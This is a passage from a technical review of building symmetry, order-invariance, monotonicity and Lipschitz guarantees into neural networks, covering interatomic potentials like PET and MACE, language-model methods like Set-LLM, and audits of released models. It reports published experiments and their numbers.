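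The Point-Edge Transformer (PET) treats the link between an atom and each of its neighbours as a token. Attention lets all the links around an atom influence one another, so a single layer can combine information about many neighbours. The largest version has 730 million parameters and was trained on several large materials datasets, with random rotations and inversions applied to the structures.

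On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET and a published eSEN model both classified 97.7% of materials correctly. PET's error in predicting heat conduction was 0.119, compared with 0.170 for eSEN and 0.125 for NequIP, another equivariant model. These PET results were obtained by averaging its predictions over a grid of rotations. Without averaging, the heat-conduction error was the same, but the error in the predicted atom positions rose from 0.060 to 0.070.

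Bigi and colleagues also trained PET on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and protein fragments. With 14 million parameters, PET had higher force errors than the small eSEN model on six of the seven test sets. With 190 million, it had lower force errors than the large eSEN model on five and lower energy errors on all seven. In this comparison, PET, the unconstrained model, gained more from scale, contrary to what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found. But two sizes of each model are too few to estimate an exponent. PET also trained for three times as many passes over the data as eSEN, though Bigi and colleagues estimate from the models' speeds that training took about the same compute.

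PET also gave a better combination of accuracy and speed than the equivariant models on SPICE, though Bigi and colleagues note that further software tuning could shift the balance either way. Predicting the forces directly, instead of calculating them as slopes of the energy, also makes a potential two to three times faster, but simulations with it may not conserve energy. Direct forces are useful for pretraining, after which Bigi and colleagues fine-tuned the 730-million-parameter model to derive its forces from the energy.

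### TransIP and a learned symmetry

In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to the training of TransIP, a transformer in which each atom is a token. A second, small network takes a rotation and a molecule's hidden features, and predicts the features of the rotated molecule. The penalty is the difference between this prediction and the features that the transformer computes for the rotated molecule. Unlike the penalty in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study, it encourages the hidden features themselves to change consistently when the molecule is rotated.

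In short training runs on a million molecules, the average force error was 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) with the penalty and 600 with augmentation alone. With four million molecules, the smallest model's errors were 147 and 180. The penalty seemed to help larger models far more, but the largest model with augmentation did worse than the smallest, so it probably hadn't trained properly. After 80 passes, TransIP came close to a small eSEN model:

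| Model | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| TransIP, 14 million parameters | 3.99 | 31.9 |
| TransIP, 85 million parameters | 2.22 | 20.4 |
| TransIP, 302 million parameters | 1.60 | 14.7 |
| Small eSEN, forces from energy | 1.89 | 11.1 |
| Medium eSEN, direct forces | 1.32 | 6.8 |
| GemNet-OC | 1.13 | 9.0 |

The largest TransIP had a lower energy error than the small eSEN but a higher force error, and the two strongest equivariant models had lower errors than it on both. On one GPU, the largest TransIP processed about 25,000 atoms per second and the smallest 160,000, compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN. For these longer runs, Elhag and colleagues also gave TransIP the distances between atoms, which rotations leave unchanged, so they still supplied some of the symmetry by hand.

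### Behaviour in simulations

A low average error doesn't guarantee a useful simulation. One common task is relaxation, which moves a structure's atoms until the forces on them vanish. Bigi and colleagues started a relaxation of titanium from a symmetric but unstable crystal structure. In an equivariant model the forces cancel exactly, so the atoms stay there, whereas PET's small asymmetries pushed them towards a more stable arrangement.

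This can be an advantage, but it can also cause errors in software that identifies crystals by their symmetry. Bigi and colleagues relaxed 256,963 structures with PET. At a tolerance of 0.01 ångströms, the software detected the original symmetry in 70% of them when PET derived forces from the energy, but in only 16% when it predicted forces directly. At a tolerance of 0.1 ångströms, the shares were 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were tiny. Users can also remove the asymmetric part of the forces if they know which symmetry the crystal should have.

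PET with forces derived from the energy gave nearly the same vibration frequencies for a stable titanium crystal whether or not relaxation had slightly distorted it. Predicting forces directly often gave noticeably different frequencies. Earlier studies that Bigi and colleagues cite found that unconstrained models usually work well in simulations of moving atoms. Randomly rotating the system at every time step stops small directional errors from building up, with almost no extra computation.

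### When equivariant features are too coarse

Built-in symmetry can also limit accuracy. The computation needed for spherical-harmonic features rises steeply with their degree, so designers cap the degree at a low value. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on quantities with components up to degree 6, taken from a quantum-mechanical description of gold. They trained each model on one arrangement of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others.

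MACE, an equivariant network, builds high-degree outputs by multiplying low-degree features. It could not fit output components that these products cannot produce, even on the training example. It fitted components that it could produce only through products, but its predictions of them for new arrangements were often no better than predicting zero. PET models with similar numbers of parameters handled nearly every component. MACE also succeeded when its own features went up to degree 6, so the lower degree cutoff caused the failures, not equivariance itself. But the smallest PET was 1.7 times faster than a MACE of the same size with features up to degree 6.

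For electron densities, the comparison with an equivariant NequIP model was closer. When both were trained on the same targets, PET was about as accurate as NequIP on familiar kinds of molecule after extra fine-tuning, but NequIP remained better on unfamiliar ones. PET could process 14 times as many atoms at once in the same memory. Abbott and colleagues also found that PET's rotation errors shrank in larger models. For some density components, however, they fell only about as fast as the other errors, so they remained a substantial share of the total.

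### Reconciling the results

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh asked how much error remains after a given amount of training. Bigi and colleagues and Elhag and colleagues gave more weight to how fast the finished model runs. An unconstrained potential can need more training to learn rotations and still take less computing time overall if it is run for billions of time steps.

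Equivariant layers often consist of many small operations, which GPUs run less efficiently than the large matrix multiplications of a standard transformer. This could erase much of the advantage that Brehmer and colleagues measured. It is a weaker objection to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, whose ranking also held when compute was measured in GPU-hours.

The conflict over potentials more likely arises because the unconstrained models are so different. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's simple network, each message depends on only two atoms. PET combines all the neighbours of an atom through attention, so it may get the benefit of detailed geometric features without equivariant layers. If such features account for most of the difference in exponents, PET's exponent could be far above 0.142.

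PET also had much larger models, many passes through the data and pretraining on direct forces. Repeated passes alone probably don't explain its success, since they didn't change the simple network's exponent. The effect of pretraining is unknown, because none of these studies compared equivariant and unconstrained models with and without pretraining at several scales. The task may also matter, since models of colliding objects and models of molecules need different geometric information.

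Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same strong architecture with and without exact symmetry. PET is a good candidate because it has an optional extension, left switched off by Bigi and colleagues, that makes its energies exactly invariant. The experiment should also include the simple unconstrained network and eSEN at several maximum degrees. All the models would need the same data, separate tuning and compute budgets well beyond one GPU, and either all or none of them should be pretrained. Researchers would then record training time and running time, and check whether curves fitted to the smaller runs predict the results of the largest ones.

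If exactly invariant PET improved faster with compute than ordinary PET, the benefit of symmetry would grow with scale. If their curves were parallel, the benefit would be constant, as in the study by Brehmer and colleagues. If the two versions of PET performed equally well and both improved much faster than the simple network, the faster improvement would come from the richer geometric features.

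## Experiments with guarantees in language models

Monotonicity and convexity are properties of functions of numbers, but words have no natural order or midpoint. Researchers have still built several guarantees into the transformers behind language models. Some ensure that the output doesn't depend on later words or on the order of a list, and others limit how the network's internal values can change.

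Attention combines information from different tokens (see the section on shared weights). It ignores their order unless the model adds position encodings, which represent each token's position. After each attention step, a feed-forward sublayer applies the same small network to each token's vector separately. A typical transformer repeats these two steps many times.

### What the causal mask guarantees

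Most language models predict each token from the ones before it. The causal mask enforces this by setting each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero. These zeros are part of the program, so training can't change them.

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) states the guarantee for a single attention layer. If two texts have the same first i tokens, the layer's output at token i is the same for both, whatever its weights, because the formula for that output contains no later token. Feed-forward sublayers act on each token separately, so they can't make the output depend on later tokens. The guarantee therefore holds at any depth, so a program can reuse the vectors it has already computed when tokens are added to the end of a text.

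Alur and colleagues also prove that the mask makes a simple reordering task impossible. The model receives a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle, and must store the list in its original order in the vectors of its input tokens. Suppose (A, B, C) arrives as (B, C, A). A must come first in the restored list, but only the last token's vector can depend on A, and no tokens come after it to hold B and C. Every shuffle that changes the order moves at least one item later, so for each such shuffle there is a list that the model can't restore. Their transformer has only attention layers, but adding feed-forward sublayers wouldn't help, because the proof relies only on the mask's guarantee.

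Two attention layers are enough if the designer removes the mask or adds blank tokens after the list. In a small experiment with ten-item lists, a model with the mask had a squared error of 2.5, the same as random guessing, while a model without the mask had an error of 0.00015.

The theorem is less restrictive in ordinary use, because a chatbot writes its answer after the list and each new token can depend on the whole list. Alur and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why intermediate "thinking" tokens help language models, even when those tokens contain no useful information.

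### Set-Based Prompting

The order of the options shouldn't affect a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question or its judgment of which of several texts is best. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly on average over the possible orders, but it answered only 23.7% of them correctly in every order.

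Removing the position encodings doesn't solve this, because a model can reconstruct the order from the causal mask alone, as Egressy and Stühmer note earlier work proved. Another solution is to run the model on every order and take a majority vote, but this takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting, which needs no further training and only one run of the model. It starts every option at the same position number and stops tokens in one option from attending to tokens in another. If the question occupies positions 1 to 5, each option starts at position 6. Swapping two options then changes neither a token's position number nor which tokens it can attend to. The text after the options can attend to all of them, but attention adds up their contributions, so their order has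 no effect.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Set-Based Prompting on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed within the range set by the normal and reversed answer orders for every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they ran some of the models on all 24 answer orders. Set-Based Prompting matched or beat the middle half of the orders for Llama 2, but did as badly as the worst order for Llama 3. One likely reason is that the models were not trained on inputs in this form.

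The guarantee applies only if the options carry no labels. With labels, swapping Paris and Rome turns "A. Paris" and "B. Rome" into "A. Rome" and "B. Paris", which changes the text of each option as well as the order. Adding numbers improved accuracy in every test order, so leaving them out to keep the guarantee lowers accuracy.

Parallel passages share the same position numbers, which also allows longer inputs. Llama 2 produced garbled text when it received a 6,018-token article in the normal way, but summarised it correctly when it received the sections in parallel. For finding a fact in one of ten documents, processing all ten in parallel was less accurate than dividing them into a few groups.

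### Set-LLM in four steps

Egressy and Stühmer make similar changes but then train the model to work with them. Set-LLM modifies an ordinary language model in four steps:

1. It removes the position encodings by giving every token position 0.
2. It replaces the causal mask with a *prefix mask*, which lets all prompt tokens attend to one another. Tokens in the response can still attend only to the prompt and to earlier response tokens.
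3. It adds new position numbers, which run in the usual way except that all options in a set start from the same number.
4. It blocks attention between different options in the same set.

After the first two steps, the model ignores the order of all the words in the prompt, and the third step restores the order within each option. Without the fourth step, the model can't tell the set "Paris is great", "London is awful" from the set "Paris is awful", "London is great", because both contain the same words at the same positions. The fourth step lets "great" draw on "Paris" in the first set and on "London" in the second.

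The proof that option order doesn't matter traces the computation through one attention layer. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and let P be the permutation matrix that reorders whole options.

- Each token keeps its position number when its option moves, so the new input is PX.
- The attention scores compare pairs of tokens, so the score matrix Z becomes PZPᵀ.
- Moving whole options doesn't change which tokens share an option, so the mask M becomes PMPᵀ.
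- The attention weights A depend only on the scores and the mask, so they become PAPᵀ.

The layer originally outputs AXW, where W is the value matrix. Its new output is

(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW),

because PᵀP is the identity. The layer is therefore equivariant to reordering the options, and so is a stack of such layers. The token from which the model predicts its answer isn't part of any option, so it stays in place and its output doesn't change.

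### What order-invariance does to accuracy

Egressy and Stühmer trained each model on about 10,000 general instructions and then on each test's own training questions. The results for Gemma 2B were:

| Test | Options | Ordinary model, average over orders | Ordinary model, correct in every order | Ordinary model, majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 84.0% | 77.3% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
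| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 56.3% | 26.9% | 59.6% | 65.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 77.9% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 80.2% |
| SIQA | 3 | 74.3% | 64.0% | 75.2% | 76.2% |

Set-LLM has only one column because its accuracy is the same for every order of the answer choices. For CommonsenseQA, the ordinary model's figures cover only 24 of the 120 orders. Across five models with one to eight billion parameters, Set-LLM was more accurate than the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 comparisons and more accurate than majority voting in 16.

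Order-invariance doesn't explain the whole gain. On ARC-Challenge, switching to a prefix mask while keeping ordinary positions raised average accuracy from 56.3% to 61.3%, although the model answered only 34.5% of questions correctly in every order. Instruction training also helped Set-LLM much more than the ordinary model. Without it, Set-LLM scored 57.8%, slightly below the 58.9% achieved by majority voting.

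The prefix mask also removes part of the causal guarantee. Prompt tokens can depend on later prompt tokens, so extending the prompt means recomputing the earlier tokens' vectors. Set-Based Prompting avoids this because it keeps a causal mask within each option.

### Images, and the effect of rounding

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used shared positions and blocked attention in three models that accept both images and text. They reordered answer options, images and worked examples, and also swapped the image and question within a prompt.

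They studied how rounding affects the guarantee by asking 75 questions, each with its answer options in 24 different orders. LLaVA, a model with seven billion parameters, gave the same answer in every order for 49.3% of the questions. The modified version did so for 93.3%, although the proof implies 100%. The remaining differences came from 16-bit arithmetic, in which adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. With 32-bit arithmetic, the modified version gave the same answer in every order for all the questions. It also did so with 16-bit arithmetic when the options' content determined the order of the additions. Egressy and Stühmer likewise used 32-bit arithmetic to test Set-LLM.

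Blocking attention can remove information that a task needs. When the image and the question could appear in either order, blocking attention between them reduced the Qwen model's average accuracy on one dataset from 79.3% to 56.5%. Allowing attention in both directions raised it to 79.9%. This mask also satisfies the conditions for invariance, because it applies the same rules to both blocks.

Cheng and colleagues then trained small additions to the attention weights on about 1,600 questions, so that each modified model matched the original model's answer probabilities. The following accuracies are averages over eight test settings:

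| Model | Original, average over orders | Original, correct in every order | Original, majority vote | Modified and retrained, correct in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 57.1% | 44.3% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen | 66.4% | 56.6% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| InternVL | 66.3% | 58.9% | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The gain in accuracy is less general than the table suggests. InternVL's accuracy, averaged over orders, rose by 3.4 percentage points, but nearly all of this came from one of the eight settings, a set of 153 questions about pairs of book images, where accuracy rose from 52.9% to 80.4%. Consistency improved much more broadly, and the share of questions answered correctly in every order rose for all three models in all eight settings.

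### Monotone feed-forward sublayers

Sign constraints are harder to apply to a whole language model. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) applied them only to the feed-forward sublayers of T5-small and left attention unconstrained. Those sublayers originally held about 24 million of the model's about 60 million parameters.

The method starts by fixing a set of directions in the space of hidden vectors. One way to find them is to train linear classifiers on pairs of prompts in which one makes a stronger statement than the other, such as a warning about severe side effects instead of just side effects. The directions form the rows of a matrix A, so the entries of Ah measure how far a hidden vector h extends along each of them. The new sublayer computes

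F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where g is a monotone network with non-negative weights and A⁺ is a matrix with AA⁺ = I. Multiplying by A gives

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah).

Neither term on the right can fall when the entries of Ah rise, so the sublayer preserves order along the chosen directions.

Cooper and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary T5-small to summarise news articles. The monotone model finished with a loss of 2.54 and the ordinary one with 2.21. On 200 test articles, the monotone model scored 24.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and the ordinary one scored 25.0, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. T5-small without this extra training scored 26.6, so the training had lowered the score.

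They then tested deliberately harmful changes to 100 inputs and counted an attack as successful if it raised the loss by more than 10%. The success rate was 69% for the original T5-small and 19% for the monotone model. The ordinary model with the same summarisation training is the fairer comparison, and its rate was 63%. The monotone model started with a higher loss, which makes a 10% rise harder to reach, but its average increase was also smaller in absolute terms, at 0.14 compared with 0.35.

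The monotone model may still have weaknesses that this attack didn't find. The attack uses the network's slopes to choose its changes, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the monotone sublayers make those slopes smaller. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a less effective search for those changes. A second kind of attack barely affected any of the models. Cooper and colleagues discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but their experiments measured only summarisation. They repeated the attacks with different random seeds, but on the same trained models.

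Cooper and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the whole transformer is monotone. Attention and normalisation, which rescales vectors between sublayers, can both reverse the order that a feed-forward sublayer preserves. For example, dividing (1, 1) and (1, 3) by their root-mean-square sizes gives (1, 1) and about (0.45, 1.34), so raising the second number lowers the first.

Order along a learned direction is also different from order in meaning. A stronger statement may produce a hidden vector that is higher along some directions and lower along others, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. Even when it applies, a direction learned from example pairs may reflect something else those pairs share, such as length.

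### Limiting how much the output can change

A function f has a *Lipschitz bound* K if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K|x − y|

for all inputs x and y. With a bound of 10, moving the input by 0.01 can't change the output by more than 0.1. The smallest such K is the function's *Lipschitz constant*. For multiplication by a matrix, it is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. When one layer feeds into another, their bounds multiply, so 12 layers that can each double a difference have a combined bound of 4,096.

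The sensitivity of standard attention has no finite bound over all possible inputs, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) recounts. Attention scores are products of token vectors, so they become more sensitive as those vectors grow. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) solved this by limiting the size of the vectors. They capped the size of the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and after every training step they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also reduced the attention scores and removed normalisation.

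Another change concerned the connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. An ordinary transformer computes x + block(x), which can double a difference even if the block has a bound of 1. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead:

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If the block has a bound of 1, so does this average.

The models have 145 million parameters and were trained to predict the next token in internet text. The third column of the table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest internal value in a batch of text.

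| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched the ordinary one but needed four times as much training text. A bound that large is useless as a guarantee of robustness. It is probably far above the true constant, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched differences as much as possible. The small internal values suggest that the model stays far from this worst case. They may also be useful in practice, since the constrained models trained stably without normalisation, whereas the same architecture without weight limits failed to train.

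A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2 and an accuracy of 60%. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published model, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the published model may not have been carefully tuned. A shallow network can therefore combine a small bound with good performance on an easier task.

Even a bound of 10 only loosely limits how much changing a word can affect the output. Embeddings are capped at a root-mean-square size of 1, so two of them can be up to 2 apart, and replacing one token with another could change the output by as much as 20.

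A more natural measure of the distance between two texts is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipsLev, a method that trains text classifiers so that each edit changes each class score by at most 1. If the top class leads by 5 points, two edits can close the gap by at most 4, so they can't change the answer. However, LipsLev uses convolutional networks, not transformers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on certified networks, calls it a first step for language.

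Work at larger scale has not yet produced a language model with a useful Lipschitz bound. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) constrains the weight matrices of language models with up to eight billion parameters. These models outperformed ones trained with two standard optimisers, and their internal values stayed bounded. But the method constrains each module separately, and limiting individual weight matrices doesn't give a transformer with standard attention a finite Lipschitz bound. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified robustness to a billion parameters, but for image classifiers, and its design avoids attention because it is hard to bound.

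### Which guarantees reach the whole model

A guarantee holds for the whole transformer only if every component preserves it. This is fairly easy for causality and order-invariance because feed-forward sublayers and normalisation treat each token separately, so designers need to control only attention and the position numbers. A Lipschitz bound can also cover the whole model, but several components must be changed first, and the bound becomes enormous unless the weight limits are strict enough to reduce accuracy. The monotonicity guarantee in T5-small covers only the individual feed-forward sublayers. Extending it to the whole model would require attention and normalisation to preserve the same order.

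## Audits of released models and running code

A proof applies to a network's formula, but users run a program on particular hardware. Testing that program can show how closely an unconstrained model has learned a property, and whether a model with a guarantee still has the property in practice.

### Testing 64 potentials without reference data

In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) ran 14 tests on 64 pretrained interatomic potentials. The tests check properties that the true energy must have, so the right answer is known exactly. Most benchmarks instead compare such models with quantum-mechanical calculations, whose results depend on the approximation used.

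The rotation test uses a cluster of 13 atoms. The test program computes the energy and forces, turns the cluster by eight random rotations, and computes them again each time. The energy should stay the same, and the forces should turn with the cluster. The score is

S = exp(−d/λ),

where d is the measured deviation and λ a fixed tolerance. For rotations, d is the average energy discrepancy in meV plus the average force discrepancy in meV/Å, and λ is 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a deviation equal to the tolerance gives 0.37. The published score is an average over ten chemical elements.

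Inverting the formula converts scores back into errors. Except for scores close to 1, these errors are only lower limits on the average deviation, because averaging can hide a few bad elements.

| Model | Rotation score | Average deviation (meV plus meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.000 | Less than 0.001 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 0.997 | About 0.003 |
| MatterSim, 1 million parameters | 0.901 | At least 0.10 |
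| UMA-S-1p1 | 0.654 | At least 0.42 |
| EquiformerV2-31M-OMat | 0.050 | At least 3.0 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | At least 7.6 |

Most families with built-in rotational equivariance, including MACE, GRACE, NequIP and Allegro, scored above 0.98 and often 1.000. The unconstrained PET, ORB and AllScAIP models scored close to zero. Any deviation of 7.6 or more gives a score that rounds to 0.000, so the test can't rank the unconstrained models. The molecular models in the section on scaling had force errors of about 7 to 32 meV/Å, so a potential can score zero even if its rotation errors are no larger than its ordinary errors.

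The two EquiformerV2 models are an exception. They scored only 0.05 and 0.02, although their architecture is meant to be equivariant. Ordinary 32-bit rounding is unlikely to explain this, since NequIP also ran in 32-bit arithmetic and its deviation was about a thousand times smaller. Testing the released program is therefore necessary even when its architecture is labelled equivariant.

Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend adding rotated copies to the training data of unconstrained models. PET's developers already rotate their training structures at random, so augmentation can still leave errors well above this tolerance.

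### Mirror images and other descriptions of a crystal

A model can be equivariant to rotations without being equivariant to reflections, because no rotation turns a left-handed glove into a right-handed one. To test for equivariance to reflections, Hänseroth and Dreßler computed the stress in a crystal and in its inverted copy, in which every atom moves to the opposite side of the centre. The two stresses should be identical, and the test tolerates a difference of up to 0.1% of the stress.

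DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 for rotations but only 0.035 on this test. The UMA models scored between 0.13 and 0.18, while MACE, GRACE and MatterSim scored close to 1. A score of 0.035 corresponds to an error of at least 0.34% of the stress, and the UMA scores correspond to about 0.2%. These errors are small but systematic. They can include a shear stress that the crystal's mirror symmetry forbids, which slowly changes the angles of the simulated cell. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its inverted copy removes the error but doubles the computation.

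Another test uses several equivalent descriptions of one crystal, made for example by renumbering its atoms, shifting them all together or choosing a different repeating cell. M3GNet scored 0.29, although its formula uses only nearby atoms and should give the same answer each time. Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect the code that finds each atom's neighbours in a skewed cell, which would mean that the program breaks a symmetry the formula has.

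They also fine-tuned a small MACE model on 572 calculations for molybdenum disulfide, using three methods. Adjusting all the weights freely gave the lowest force error. The resulting model still passed the rotation and mirror tests to machine precision, because training can't break a built-in symmetry. But its overall score fell from 0.91 to 0.04. When it was used to simulate a sulfur crystal that should have stayed at 300 K, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps and the simulation failed at step 140. The original model and the other two fine-tuned versions completed all 10,000 steps.

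### How much of the error comes from imperfect symmetry

A near-zero score doesn't say how much an unconstrained model would gain from exact symmetry. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measure this by rotating a molecule, predicting its forces and rotating the prediction back. An equivariant model gives the same result for every rotation. If μ is the average of these results over all rotations, then

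mean squared error = squared error of μ + average squared distance from μ.

The last term is zero only for an equivariant model, and it is exactly what averaging over all rotations would remove.

For EScAIP, an unconstrained force model, the symmetry term fell to about 0.1% of the error on held-out data within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. The initial drop happened with as few as 500 training molecules, but with 500 or 5,000 the symmetry error later rose. Shen and colleagues attribute the fast learning to the loss, which is much smoother for the symmetry term than for the rest. Proteína, which generates protein structures by removing noise, learned rotations less completely. After a million steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for up to 6% of its error at one noise level near the end of denoising, but 0.04% for pure noise.

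Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, trained a PET model from scratch and measured the ratio of the spread of its back-rotated predictions to its total error. The median ratio was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for directly predicted stresses. Squaring these ratios makes them roughly comparable with the previous figures and gives about 1%, 10% and 7%. PET's symmetry errors can be much smaller than its other errors and still exceed the audit's strict tolerance.

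### Symmetries that are slow to learn

PET learns some symmetries late. Domina and colleagues trained it on 1,000 slightly distorted copies of one small molecule to predict a number that changes sign when the molecule is reflected. The error barely changed for about 120 passes through the data, then dropped steeply when hidden features that change sign under reflection suddenly grew stronger. To produce such a number, the network must combine at least three directions, which it hardly does with its initial random weights.

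A second target, part of the electron density, varies much more finely with direction. The standard PET failed to learn it in 2,000 passes and predicted values close to zero. Its symmetry error fell because zero is the same after any rotation. The same architecture learned the target once its inputs described directions in more detail.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes from points on them. To test invariance, they compared its class probabilities before and after transforming each shape. The model needed few augmented copies to learn invariance to shifts and uniform scaling, and somewhat more for rotations. Combinations of these were harder to learn on a standard set of object shapes. General stretching and shearing were harder still, and even many augmented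 copies did not produce good invariance.

Attention may explain why rotations are fairly easy. In a simplified form of attention, the score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢᵀBxⱼ for a learned matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, which rotations preserve. After training with 16 rotated copies of each shape, the model's attention weights stayed almost constant as a test shape was rotated.

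Hidden layers are harder to test because nobody specifies how their values should transform. Gruver and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's response to very small transformations, but assumed that hidden features simply move with the image. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) avoids this assumption. It measures how much information a layer's values for an image share with its values for the rotated image, because in an equivariant layer each set of values determines the other.

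Schlesinger and colleagues tested an edge filter on all 65,536 possible 4 × 4 images with two pixel values, measuring the information shared between its outputs before and after rotation. A half-turn only reverses the sign of the output, so the shared information was 1, the maximum. For a quarter-turn it was 0.195, which rules out equivariance. A value of 1 doesn't prove equivariance, because the two sets of outputs could determine each other without following the rules of a group. In real networks, where shared information is impractical to calculate, they use a measure of geometric similarity instead. Augmentation usually increased this similarity.

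### Why shifting a photograph changes the answer

Convolution is equivariant to shifts, but most convolutional networks also shrink their feature maps, which can break the equivariance. Max pooling, for example, often keeps the larger value of each neighbouring pair. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, …, which pooling turns into 1, 3, 5, …. If the input moves by one place and starts at 1, pooling gives 2, 4, 6, …, which is not a shifted copy of the first result.

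Moving the input by two places gives 3, 5, 7, …, which is the original result moved by one. The guarantee therefore covers only even shifts, and with five such pooling layers, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. This is a form of *aliasing*, in which sampling too sparsely makes fine detail look different depending on where the sampling starts.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) showed that small shifts can drastically change a network's prediction. Augmentation helped only for images very similar to typical training images. Zhang's remedy, described in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026), takes the maximum at every position and blurs the result before discarding values. This makes networks much more stable, but not exactly invariant. Chaman and Dokmanić's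 adaptive sampling instead keeps the set of positions with the most energy, so the chosen positions move with the image.

The problem persists in newer networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports how often vision transformers keep the same prediction when an ImageNet photograph shifts at random:

| Model | Accuracy | Same prediction, whole-pixel shifts | Same prediction, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
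| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| XCiT-Nano with adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Alias-free XCiT-Nano | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |

Adaptive sampling is exact for whole-pixel shifts but not for half-pixel ones. The alias-free design nearly removes both problems without losing accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that a convolutional network's accuracy rises and falls as the image shifts, peaking where the shift matches the pooling spacing.

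The whole-pixel shifts in the table wrap around, so they don't test what happens at the edges of an ordinary photograph. Many networks surround the image with zeros so that filters can operate there. A filter that adds three neighbouring values then turns 1, 1, 1, 1 into 2, 3, 3, 2. Later layers can detect where the border is from the lower values at the ends.

### Rounding preserves order but not convexity

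Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Rounding a non-negative weight never makes it negative, and equal weights remain equal if the program rounds them by the same rule. The stored weights therefore still meet these constraints, but the program also rounds the results of its calculations.

Rounding preserves order, meaning that if x ≤ y, then x rounded is at most y rounded. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (Mikaitis, 2023) uses this to prove that a sum remains monotone if a computer adds the terms in a fixed order and rounds each step in the standard way. The same holds for a sum of inputs multiplied by non-negative weights, so a network with such weights stays monotone in practice if the code for its activation is also monotone.

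Convexity doesn't survive in the same way. Take the function 0.4x and round its output to the nearest whole number:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Rounded value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rounded values never fall, so the function is still monotone. But it is not convex, because its value at 2 is 1, which is more than 0.5, the average of its values at 1 and 3. A search for the minimum that starts at 3 and tries one step at a time finds no improvement at 2 and may stop, although the value at 1 is lower. Number formats used in practice have much finer steps, so the violations are usually tiny.

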